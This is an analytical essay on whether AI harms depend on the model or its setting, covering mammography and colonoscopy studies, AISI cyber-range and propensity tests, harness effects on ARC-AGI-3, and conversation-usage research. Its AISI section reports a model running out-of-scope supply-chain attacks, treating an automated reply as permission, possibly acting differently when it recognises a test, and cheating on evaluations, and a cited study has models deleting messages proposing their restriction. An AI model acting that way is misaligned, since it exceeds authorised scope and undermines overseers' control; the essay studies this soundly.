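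ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports that, in groups of almost equal size, screening with AI found 338 cancers and screening without it found 262. If all 76 extra cancers would otherwise have caused symptoms within two years, interval cancers should have fallen by about 76, but they fell by 11. Some of the other extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have harmed the woman. Most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes, which is encouraging, but the benefit of finding them early remains uncertain, and the results of later screening rounds will be more informative.

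MASAI saved work by having only one radiologist read most examinations. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which AI read mammograms in addition to two radiologists. That design can find more cancers, but it can't halve the initial reading. Single reading is safe only if the software rarely gives a low score to a cancer that one radiologist would miss, so MASAI's success depended on the model as well as the workflow. The trial used one AI product, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists, so a programme that differs in any of these would need to check its own results.

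### What happens to unaided skill

Clinicians at Penda seemed to learn from their tool, but Agweyu and colleagues warn that prolonged reliance on AI could erode clinicians' skills. They cite a study by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that highlights possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. Doctors continued to do some examinations without it, so the researchers could compare their unaided work before and after the software was introduced.

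In the three months before the AI software arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4 per cent of 648 colonoscopies done without AI, a fall of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so the result is worrying if AI caused it. A test of the software would not have revealed such an effect, because it would appear only when doctors worked without the software.

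The design cannot show that AI was the cause. The researchers compared two periods and had no group of centres that went without the software, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed. The workload rose from 795 colonoscopies in the first period to about 1,380 in the second, counting those done with and without AI, and busier doctors may look less carefully. The patients may also have differed in ways the researchers could not fully adjust for.

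Another of the study's figures points towards such explanations. In the second period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of the colonoscopies they did with AI, which is also below the earlier unaided rate. If dependence on the software were the only change, one would expect doctors to do at least as well with it as they had before. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill, though they might get out of the habit of searching the whole screen. For a firmer answer, researchers would need to randomise which centres receive the software and regularly test the same doctors without it.

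## Automated tests that vary the model or its setting

The Polish colonoscopy study could not separate the effect of the AI software from that of a busier winter. Automated tests largely avoid this problem because researchers can repeat a task many times and change one thing at a time. They can give several models the same task, tools and instructions and see whether the results differ. They can also keep the same model and change the software around it, its instructions or the person it is advising. This allows a fairer comparison of how much the model and the setting each contribute.

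How much of the difference in results is due to the model depends on which models and settings the researchers choose, so these tests do not give a single figure. Two models released a month apart will usually differ less than two released years apart, and rewording an instruction will usually matter less than taking away a model's memory. A change of setting may also help one model much more than another.

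### One simulated network, several models

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Attacking it takes 32 steps, from surveying the network to taking it over completely, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI gave each model initial access to the network and instructions to attack it.

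AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Claude Mythos Preview, a newer Anthropic model, averaged 22 and was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10.

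With so few attempts, the rise from three successes to six could easily be luck. But the later version also completed a second simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts, and the earlier version had never completed it. A test result therefore applies to a particular version of a model and may not hold for the next, even when both have the same name, as these did.

These results count against the strong form of the claim because the models performed very differently on the same network. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that taking over a simulated network harms nobody, and that the harm from a real attack would depend on the attacker and the victim. That is true, but any attacker who wanted to take over a network like this one would get further with Mythos Preview than with Opus 4.6. A developer can use the test to decide which model needs tighter access controls without knowing anything about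 its customers.

The gap between models was wider still on Zero Energy, a harder network that AISI described in December 2026. It has stronger security controls, and its designers did not plant a route for an attacker to find. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra reached their goal in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, by Vishal Mathur of the *Hindustan Times*, reports 12 successes in 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 in 11 for GPT-6 Astra, with one further run cut short by an unrelated fault.

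The difference is too large to be luck, but the network was set up incorrectly. Its router let the Astra models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to be reachable only after a break-in, so their success does not show that they could have got in from outside. The comparison with Sol is still fair if Sol had the same advantage, which seems likely because the fault was in the network.

Changes in training can also make a model safer. In October 2026 AISI reported on filtering training data as a safeguard for openly available protein models. It found the filtering effective and selective, but not necessarily durable if someone trains the model further. This safeguard works entirely through the model's training, which is hard to reconcile with the strong form of the claim. But how long the safeguard lasts depends on who downloads the model and what they do with it.

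### Going outside the assigned scope

The network attack tests measured capability, since AISI had told the models to attack. Another AISI test, published on 28 September 2026, measured propensity. AISI gave models a security exercise with a limited scope inside a simulation and counted how often they completed an attack on software outside that scope. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 in none. AISI had switched off the filters that OpenAI normally uses to block such activity.

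This is better evidence against the strong form than the capability results are. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is mainly about misuse, but nobody asked for the out-of-scope attacks here, and one model carried them out more than four times as often as another in the same simulation. An organisation choosing between the two for similar work, without OpenAI's filters, would have good reason to worry more about Astra.

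The setting also affected what Astra did. When AISI reworded the instructions to explicitly limit the exercise to a list of local systems, Astra still occasionally attacked outside targets. It often sent requests for permission before attacking. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Sol and GPT-5.5 never sent such requests. A workplace supervisor who read and refused the requests might have stopped Astra, but would have had no such opportunity with the other two models. The gap between the models could therefore be much smaller under close supervision, though AISI's published rates are not enough to tell.

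By contrast, OpenAI's own evaluations found Astra less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. Both findings could be correct, because OpenAI reports an overall result and AISI's comes from one kind of simulated exercise. But together they make it hard to assume that the 29.2 per cent figure for Astra would hold in every product. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, similarly warns that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

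Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) varied 12 features of a setting in *Propensity Inference* to find out which ones affect how AI models behave. AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* explains the method. The researchers built 11 simulated environments in which a model could do something its operators would not want, such as deleting messages that proposed restricting it. They ran 23 models through these environments more than 600,000 times, switching each feature on or off at random. The features included whether people were monitoring the model, whether something threatened its continued operation, and the date on which the scenario took place.

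Two of the most influential features were giving the model an explicit goal and implying that the people in the scenario had different aims. Each changed the rate of unwanted behaviour by a factor of roughly 1.5. Instructions also had large effects, especially those telling the model to avoid actions that people would disapprove of, or to consult people when unsure. An operator can therefore make the same model behave noticeably better or worse by changing its instructions.

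Comparing that factor of 1.5 with the more than fourfold difference between Astra and Sol does not show that the model matters more, because the figures come from different tests and Astra and Sol are only two models. AISI's own results also need caution. About half of the changes in behaviour came from features that altered the model's incentives and half from other features, but AISI warns that a different choice of features might have produced a different split.

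### One model in two harnesses

A *harness* is the software around a model that manages its memory, tools and repeated attempts. The model itself retains nothing from one request to the next, so on a long task the harness has to resend whatever information the model needs to continue.

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark run by the organisation ARC Prize, shows how large the effect can be. It consists of simple turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the aim by trying things. The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra's best score was 62.7 per cent with its standard harness and 99.9 per cent with a harness that uses OpenAI's features for managing context.

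The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI's features also preserve the model's private reasoning from before each move, and they condense a long history so the model can keep using its earlier work. The trained network is the same in both cases.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown in July why this makes such a difference, by examining GPT-5.6 Sol's poor results. The official harness threw away Sol's reasoning after every action, so Sol had to interpret the game afresh each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters, so Sol could no longer see its early moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history, Sol's score on the public games nearly tripled.

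| Model and games | Standard harness | With OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, semi-private games, maximum reasoning | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra, semi-private games, reasoning turned off | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The widely reported jump from 62.7 to 99.9 per cent is a slightly unfair comparison, because Astra reached the higher score at a lower reasoning setting. Switching from the standard harness to OpenAI's raised the score by 36 points with maximum reasoning and by 61.5 points with reasoning turned off. Astra scored higher in OpenAI's harness without reasoning than in the standard harness with maximum reasoning.

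Many news reports made a worse comparison, between Astra's 99.9 per cent and Sol's official score of 7.8 per cent, although the two models had used different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet's own launch coverage did this. The new model and the new harness both contributed a great deal to the 92-point gap. About 55 points appear when Astra replaces Sol in the standard harness, and the other 37 when Astra moves to OpenAI's. The split might differ if one changed the harness first, but even with OpenAI's features Sol scored only 38.3 per cent, well below Astra without them, and Sol's standard scores suggest that the public games are the easier set.

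OpenAI argues that evaluators should use the settings it uses in its own products. It has an obvious interest in higher scores, but its argument is sound if a test is meant to predict how those products will perform. ARC Prize keeps the standard harness to compare models from different companies under identical conditions. It now reports both scores.

In safety testing, a weak harness can make a dangerous model look harmless. If a developer had to show that Sol could not perform some dangerous task, and tested it in a harness that erased its reasoning after every step, the result would be close to worthless, because any customer could switch to better settings. AISI acknowledges a similar limit in its tests of short cyber tasks. It uses simple software and a low cap on computing so that it can compare models over time, and it says both choices understate what the models can do.

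The harness results support the weak form of the claim. They also show that "a test of the model alone" is less exact than it sounds, since some software always has to connect the model to the task. They provide little evidence about users or institutions. The features that helped Astra came from the company that trained it, so the numbers in the table are consistent with the view that developers should do most of the safety work.

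### The same advice for different people

Changing the user may matter even when the model and its answer stay the same. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 48 questions about health and money, which were based on what people ask on Reddit and included no personal details. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered them.

The researchers recruited people with postgraduate degrees who reported professional experience in healthcare or financial advice. They asked these recruits to invent clients of low, medium and high vulnerability and describe each by 14 characteristics, such as income, debt, health and family situation. Highly vulnerable clients had several problems at once. The researchers kept three profiles at each vulnerability level for each of eight themes.

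Another OpenAI model, o3, then gave each answer a safety score from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), based on how likely the advice was to cause harm, how severe the harm could be and how adequate the warnings were. It scored each answer once for a generic user and again using a client's profile.

| Average safety score for GPT-5's answers | Money | Health |
|---|---|---|
| Generic user | 5.0 | 5.1 |
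| Low-vulnerability client | 5.8 | 5.4 |
| Medium-vulnerability client | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| High-vulnerability client | 3.2 | 3.0 |

On this scale, 5 means safe and 3 means somewhat unsafe. All three models scored 1.8 to 2.2 points lower for highly vulnerable clients, while the models differed by less than half a point. The user's vulnerability affected the scores far more than the choice of model did. However, all three were leading models of about the same age, and a much weaker model might have differed more from the others.

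In one case the question was how to lose weight without a gym or an expensive diet plan. The answer gave ordinary advice about eating less and tracking progress, which would suit many adults. But the client in the profile was a 17-year-old recovering from anorexia, for whom such advice could trigger a relapse. The answer told people with a history of disordered eating to see a professional, but only at the end.

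The other published case is less convincing. A man with unstable earnings and credit-card debt asked what to do with a small inheritance. The answer recommended putting the money in a savings account while he decided, then paying off expensive debt. Kempermann and colleagues object that the savings would earn less than his debt cost him, but the account was only a temporary step. Their complaint that the answer used too much financial jargon for a man with little technical knowledge is fairer.

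Part of the gap also comes from how the researchers set up the rating. The instructions allowed o3 to subtract a point for highly vulnerable clients and add one for clients with strong resources, so up to one of the two points could reflect this rule rather than the advice. The instructions also asked whether the warnings suited the particular client, which is a hard standard for an answer written without any knowledge of the client. The researchers did not check the scores against human experts, and they acknowledge that the exact size of the gap depends on these choices, so its direction is more credible than its size.

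Users could supply the missing facts themselves, so the researchers added up to five personal details to each question and collected new answers. For highly vulnerable clients, this reduced the gap by about half or more on questions about money and by over a third on questions about health. The details that professionals thought most relevant and those that users said they would be most likely to mention had similar effects, because the two lists were almost the same.

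Narayanan and Kapoor's point about missing context therefore applies to honest users as well as attackers. The best argument for the strong form is that the same answer can be safe for one person and risky for another, so no test can label it safe for everyone. But the models gave safer answers when they had more information about the user, so a developer could reduce the risk by training a model to ask about a person's circumstances before giving advice. Kempermann and colleagues tested only single questions, so they could not measure how much asking would help.

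### What the simulations leave out

The cyber tests did not include people responding to the attacks. AISI says that The Last Ones had no active defenders and that models were not penalized for setting off alerts. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but no security team. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, the British agency that helped AISI review the network's security, warned that the results do not show that a model could evade a capable security team.

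Other omissions could make the results too reassuring. A real attacker might steer the model, give it better software or spend more on computing, and AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. Zero Energy was also small, with no cloud services, real users or the old equipment that most organisations accumulate. Haigh noted that it may have been more secure than many real networks. The simulation could therefore overstate or understate the danger to a given company, depending on that company's defences.

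These tests also lack real users. The out-of-scope test used an automated reply in place of a supervisor, and *Safe for Whom?* used a written profile in place of a client. Neither test included anyone who could misread an answer, ignore it or ask a friend. Such stand-ins would not have reproduced the behavior of the physicians who left GPT-5.4's good suggestions out of their plans.

Models may also recognise that they are in a simulation. AISI considers this the main limitation of its out-of-scope results, because Astra may have behaved differently after noticing signs of the simulation. AISI still thinks the same behaviour is possible outside a simulation, partly because models had reached real systems during earlier tests. Capability scores also need checking, since AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

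A simulation also stays fixed, while a real deployment changes over time. Penda's clinicians learned from their tool over several months, and its managers changed how the tool was used. Companies fix security weaknesses, and attackers look for new ones. The systems in Zero Energy had only the security updates available before September 2026, so the result is weak evidence about a network with later updates.

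AISI can fix some of these problems by varying the setting more. Mathur reports that the next version of Zero Energy will isolate its parts better and start models from two positions, one outside the network and one inside. By testing the same models from both positions, AISI could measure how much of their success depends on starting with access to the network.

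## Records of how people use deployed systems

AISI could count how often GPT-6 Astra attacked outside software because its researchers had decided in advance to look for such attacks. Anthropic says it studies its customers' conversations partly because evaluations rely on knowing what to look for, while sorting real conversations can reveal uses that no one predicted. But people tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and company plans, so companies that run chatbots have developed ways to count what users do without letting researchers read the conversations.

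### Classifying conversations without reading them

OpenAI's researchers sorted messages into categories they had fixed beforehand. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, describe the procedure:

1. Software took a random sample of conversations and picked one message from each.
2. A language model removed names and other identifying details.
3. Another model read the message, along with up to ten earlier ones from the same conversation, and chose a label from a fixed list.
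4. The researchers received the labels and never saw the messages.

A request such as "10 more" is unclear without the earlier messages. In the researchers' invented example, those messages show that the user wants ten more cultural activities to do with teenagers. To compare occupations, an outside company matched some users to public information about their jobs. It released no figure for any group of fewer than 100 people. If only 99 anaesthetists used ChatGPT, for example, they would be counted in a broader group such as medical professionals.

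Anthropic's tool, once called Clio and now Anthropic Insights, can also find categories that nobody listed in advance. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains that Claude reads each conversation in a sample and answers the researchers' questions about it, such as what task the user is working on. Software turns each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings have similar numbers. According to *Clio* (2024), the paper that introduced the tool, a standard procedure, k-means clustering, then uses these numbers to sort the answers into a set number of groups. Claude writes a description of each group, and researchers see only the descriptions and the number of conversations.

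The tool drops any group with too few conversations or accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how private information might leak from this kind of analysis, gives 50 conversations as an example of the minimum. A model also rates each description from 1 to 5 for privacy. Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify someone from a set of results. They could not, though they linked one group to a popular open-source project by its distinctive wording. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users substantially, which will protect people better but hide more rare uses. A dangerous use might involve only a few dozen people.

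### Where errors enter

Both methods rely on a model to judge what each conversation was about. Claude will answer almost any question about a conversation, even when it contains little evidence. Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of asking Claude to infer each user's attitude to running. Claude might infer that someone who wanted book recommendations dislikes running, because reading is stationary. Similarly, if Claude is asked what went wrong in each conversation, it will report a problem every time unless "nothing" is a permitted answer.

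Claude also tends to overstate harms, partly because its instructions encourage it to name them clearly. For example, ordinary legal guidance may end up in a group labelled "uncredentialed legal advice". When Anthropic first checked the tool by hand, about 3 per cent of conversations did not clearly fit the description of their group. That figure covers only the topics of conversations, and Anthropic did not check the tool's judgements of users' emotions or Claude's behaviour, which are harder to make and matter more for safety. The tool also puts each conversation in only one group, although about a tenth cover several topics.

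Mistakes like these are hard to catch because nobody can go back and read the conversations. Both companies therefore tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of conversations whose users agreed to publication, so that people could label the same conversations and see whether the model agreed. But WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's own traffic. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that some questions worked well on WildChat and then produced misleading categories on Claude's own traffic. In one case Anthropic withheld all the answers to a question from researchers at Oxford because it strongly suspected that poor wording had spoiled them. OpenAI also used WildChat to measure how often its classifiers agreed with human readers, so agreement may be lower for ChatGPT's own messages.

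### What people ask ChatGPT

By July 2025, about 700 million people were sending ChatGPT 18 billion messages each week. Chatterji and colleagues, all but one of whom had a position at OpenAI, classified messages from about 1.1 million conversations held between May 2024 and June 2025. Most of those messages were unrelated to paid work.

| Messages a day | June 2024 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 213 million (47%) | 716 million (27%) |
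| Everything else | 238 million (53%) | 1,911 million (73%) |

The number of work messages more than tripled, even as their share of all messages fell. Most of the fall in share came from existing users changing their habits rather than from new users with different interests.

Practical guidance, information and writing made up nearly 80 per cent of use. About two-thirds of the writing requests asked ChatGPT to edit, translate or otherwise change text the user supplied. Computer programming, which developers test heavily, accounted for only 4.2 per cent of messages, while requests for tutoring or teaching accounted for 10.2 per cent. Tutoring should leave a pupil able to solve the next problem. A benchmark that checks whether a model solves maths problems correctly cannot show whether the pupil has learned to do this or has simply copied out the answer.

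The figure for programming is low partly because the study covers only ChatGPT's free and paid consumer plans, and many programmers had moved to separate coding tools. The study leaves out business and education plans, people who were not logged in, users who gave their age as under 18, and anyone who had opted out of training on their messages. It also leaves out banned accounts, so it is a poor guide to deliberate misuse.

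Chatterji and colleagues also tried to measure quality by having a model judge from each user's next message whether the user was satisfied. By July 2025, signs of satisfaction were more than four times as common as signs of dissatisfaction. But people can be satisfied with wrong answers, and the physicians in the dermatology study liked some because a citation seemed to support them. People may also like replies that are bad for them, which was the problem with a GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. Technical help had one of the lowest satisfaction ratings, perhaps because users find out quickly when code does not run but may never learn that advice was poor.

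### One model in several products

Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), the newest in a series on how people use Claude, samples conversations every day, whereas earlier editions each covered a single week. In Claude's chat product and Cowork, a product for longer tasks, personal use rose from about 35 per cent of conversations on weekdays to just under 50 per cent at weekends. These figures are not directly comparable with ChatGPT's 73 per cent, because OpenAI counted messages and classified them only by whether they were for work, while Anthropic counted conversations and put coursework in a separate category.

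Daily sampling also shows when people most rely on a model for a particular kind of help. On 14 April, the day before the American tax deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A flaw in a model's tax advice would therefore do much of its damage within a few days, and a score on a set of tax questions doesn't measure that timing.

The most useful evidence in the June report comes from comparing products that run the same models. Anthropic rated how much users left to Claude's judgement in each conversation, from 1 for none to 5 for an extreme amount. Sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, scored 0.37 points higher on average than conversations in chat and Cowork. About two-thirds of this gap arose because people delegated more in Claude Code when producing the same kinds of output. For example, a typical blog post took 13 rounds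 of discussion in chat or Cowork but a single instruction in Claude Code.

Claude Code sessions more often run on Anthropic's most capable models, which might have explained the gap. But among conversations that used Sonnet models, the difference between products was still 0.26 points. Anthropic suggests that the product is probably more important than the model. The comparison cannot establish that, because people who choose Claude Code may already prefer to hand work over. It does support the weaker claim that a test of Sonnet alone would not show how closely people supervise its work.

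Businesses that connect Claude to their own software delegate even more to it. In the January 2026 edition of its report, Anthropic found that in just over half of conversations on its consumer site, people were learning, getting feedback or working through a task with Claude. Most of the traffic from businesses' software still consisted of tasks that Claude completed with little human input. An error in that traffic may therefore reach a customer or a database before anyone sees it, although records of requests to the model cannot show what checks a business applies afterwards.

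National totals can mislead about who uses a model. India is Claude's second-largest market but ranks 101st of 116 countries in use per working-age person, according to The Indian Express' *India is the No. 2 market for Claude* (2026). Four areas with large technology industries or cities account for over half of Indian use, and about 45 per cent of the tasks in India belong to software occupations. Uses and growth rates also vary by country. In 2025 Anthropic reported that people in Brazil used Claude for translation and language learning about six times as often as the global average. ChatGPT grew especially fast in countries with a national income of $10,000 to $40,000 per person.

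Anthropic found earlier that people in lower-income countries more often hand Claude a whole task, even after accounting for differences in the tasks. If that pattern holds, the same error rate could do more harm in those countries because fewer people would be checking the work as it proceeds, but nobody has measured whether it does.

Users' experience also appears to matter. PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10% more and the gap is widening* (2026) describes Anthropic's analysis of a million conversations from February 2026, in which people who had used Claude for six months or longer succeeded more often than newer users. The gap remained after Anthropic controlled for the task, the model and the country. Practice may explain the gap, but people whose early attempts failed may also have stopped using Claude, leaving those it suited from the start.

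### Small rates and hundreds of millions of users

Emotional support is the clearest example of a use that standard tests had neglected. In October 2025, nearly three years after ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* announced that the company would add emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for new models, which already covered suicide and self-harm. The announcement also estimated how many users showed signs of each problem in a given week.

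TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025) reports that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time. The user counts in the table are OpenAI's percentages multiplied by 800 million.

| Possible sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent, stated explicitly | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
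| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |

This is why the formula for expected impact includes the number of uses. A tester who sampled 1,000 users at random would expect to find one or two with signs of suicidal planning and might well find none. Adding the rows together would count some people more than once, because one person can show several signs. The figures do not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. Some of these people would have been in danger anyway, and talking to ChatGPT may have helped some and harmed others.

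OpenAI warns that such conversations are difficult to detect and that small changes in method can alter the estimates considerably. The arithmetic of rare events explains why:

**Share flagged = (share at risk × share of them the detector catches) + (share not at risk × share of them it flags by mistake)**

Suppose a detector catches 80 per cent of the people at risk and flags 0.15 per cent of 800 million users. If it wrongly flags one in 10,000 of those who are not at risk, about 1.4 million users are at risk. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, only about 500,000 are. Both numbers are large, but the first is almost three times the second, even though the detector would be right about at least 99.9 per cent of the people not at risk in either case. These error rates are invented because OpenAI did not publish its own with the estimates, and it may already have corrected the estimates for some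 errors.

OpenAI also used the records to check whether a new version of GPT-5 behaved better. Clinicians helped OpenAI write guidelines for good responses, and the company then compared how often the old and new versions failed to meet them. The percentages for its automated tests in the next table are calculated from the scores it published.

| Fall in responses that did not fully meet the guidelines | OpenAI's automated tests | Real conversations |
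|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 94% | About 80% |
| Psychosis, mania and related problems | 89% | 65% |

The tests correctly predicted an improvement in every category, but in two of the three, the improvement OpenAI observed in use was smaller than predicted. One reason may be that the tests contain unusually hard cases. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* says that the company built the new tests around conversations that its existing models were handling badly.

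These results count against the strong form of the claim, because a model's responses to distressed people improved after OpenAI retrained it. Part of the improvement in real conversations may have come from OpenAI also sending some sensitive conversations to safer models. The guidelines describe what a response should contain, and the clinicians agreed on that only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. OpenAI did not report whether better responses led more people to call a crisis line or see a doctor.

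### Emotional use and time spent

Earlier in 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had tried to connect conversations with users' well-being. Phang and colleagues' *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* used automatic classifiers to look for emotional cues in over 3 million conversations, and surveyed more than 4,000 users. A small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations, so an average over all users would be little help in understanding the people most likely to become dependent.

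The two organisations also ran a four-week randomised experiment with nearly 1,000 people, which Fang and colleagues describe in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. The researchers assigned each participant to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to have personal conversations, impersonal ones or conversations on any subject they chose. They asked everyone to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day.

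The settings had mixed effects, so the results don't give designers a simple way to reduce both loneliness and dependence. Voice at first seemed better than text at limiting both, but this advantage shrank among heavy ChatGPT users, especially those with the neutral voice. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than conversations on subjects they chose freely, but tended to make them less dependent on the chatbot.

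The results for time spent were more consistent. In every version, people who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But the researchers set only a minimum amount of daily use, so loneliness may have led people to talk to the chatbot for longer, or a bad month may have increased both. The study supports causal conclusions about voice and subject because they were randomly assigned, but its results for time are only correlations, like those of an ordinary survey. To test the effect of time, researchers would have to assign different daily limits at random. They would also need a group without a chatbot to find out whether using one at all makes people lonelier.

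A later survey of Claude users found almost no relationship between time spent on Claude and well-being. Anthropic questioned 2,192 people in March 2026 and 624 of them again in September, according to Anews' *Intentional Claude users report higher well-being, Anthropic study finds* (2026). Those who felt in control of their use reported higher life satisfaction, and those who felt resigned to using AI reported lower. These findings differ from the MIT result but don't refute it, because life satisfaction is a broader measure than loneliness and the people and products were different. They also don't show that deliberate use makes people happier, since someone whose life is going well may feel more in control of most things.

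Six months later, participants rated their own capabilities slightly lower, down from 4.21 to 4.12 out of 5. The drop was 0.27 points among those aged 18 to 24. Anthropic found no evidence that changes in their use of Claude explained it. More than two-thirds of the original participants did not answer the second survey, so the people whose experience had changed most could easily be missing.

### Who holds the records, and what is missing from them

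A few companies hold nearly all the data on how people use AI, as Anthropic itself acknowledges. Outsiders usually have to rely on what those companies publish, and a company can choose which questions to ask about its own product. Surveys of business adoption avoid this problem but cannot show what users typed to the AI.

In 2026 Anthropic let groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR design their own studies, each covering roughly 250,000 conversations. The Stanford group found that in over half of the conversations, people gave Claude a consequential task, meaning one that affects other people or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly did such work themselves. The researchers could publish unwelcome findings, but Anthropic chose the groups, ran the analysis on its own computers, and removed or altered a small part of the results, mostly where they described ways around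 its safeguards. The researchers also could not read any of the conversations to check surprising numbers.

The company usually cannot see what happens after a conversation either. If someone asks about chest pain and then closes the window, the record looks the same whether they went to hospital, went to bed or asked a different chatbot. Some people may return to report a good or bad result, but they are unlikely to be typical.

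Usage records also seldom include a comparison group. METR had Claude estimate from the conversations how long programmers' tasks would have taken without AI. Its early results suggest that newer models save considerably more time than older ones, which would be evidence that the model matters. When METR tested the method on tasks from a previous study, Claude's estimates correlated with the actual times. The estimates could still be consistently too high, and the programmers in METR's first trial badly misjudged their own speed.

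Penda Health could study how its tool affected patients' health because it randomly chose which clinicians saw the alerts and then phoned the patients. A chatbot company could easily randomize too, by giving a new feature to a random half of its users first. Learning what happened to those users is harder, because the company would have to ask them or match their conversations to other records, and the methods that protect their privacy are designed to make such matching difficult. Anthropic has begun to survey users, and its June report linked the answers of about 9,700 people to samples of their sessions. Most respondents said they were learning more with AI, but Anthropic notes that people can report this while their skills are declining.

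## Data on output, jobs and adoption

Records of conversations show what people ask AI to do, but an employer also wants to know how much more its staff produce, and a government wants to know who loses work. Large gains on single tasks often shrink before they reach those results, and a short formula helps to explain why. Suppose AI speeds up a share *p* of the work in some process by a factor *s* and leaves the rest as it was:

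**Overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)**

In a hypothetical software project that lasts 100 days, 30 days are spent writing code. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, those 30 days become 3 and the project takes 73 days, so it is finished about 1.37 times as fast. A model that wrote code instantly would raise this only to about 1.43. The manager would gain more by finding further work for the existing model. If it could do 60 of the 100 days' work ten times as fast, the project would take 46 days, about 2.17 times as fast as without AI.

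The formula assumes the remaining 70 days stay the same. In practice they could get longer, because somebody has to check the extra code, or shorter, if AI also does some of the checking. Software development is a good place to measure this, because programmers' tools record most stages of the work.

### One company's attempt to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which colleagues normally review before someone merges it into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

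Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. Not all of that rise is due to AI, so the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they first used AI, relative to colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level. About 12 per cent came when a developer started using AI, and the rest built up with use.

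The design assumes that developers who adopted AI would otherwise have followed the same trend as the rest. Output was flat before adoption, which supports this assumption. But the company did not choose at random who used AI, and the estimated effect varies with the method. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, give gains of about 14 and 18 per cent, neither clearly different from zero. The researchers think these estimates are too low because the methods attribute the company-wide surge in early 2026 to the time period rather than to AI.

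Engineers probably didn't game the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, because the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. These figures don't show whether customers wanted the added code.

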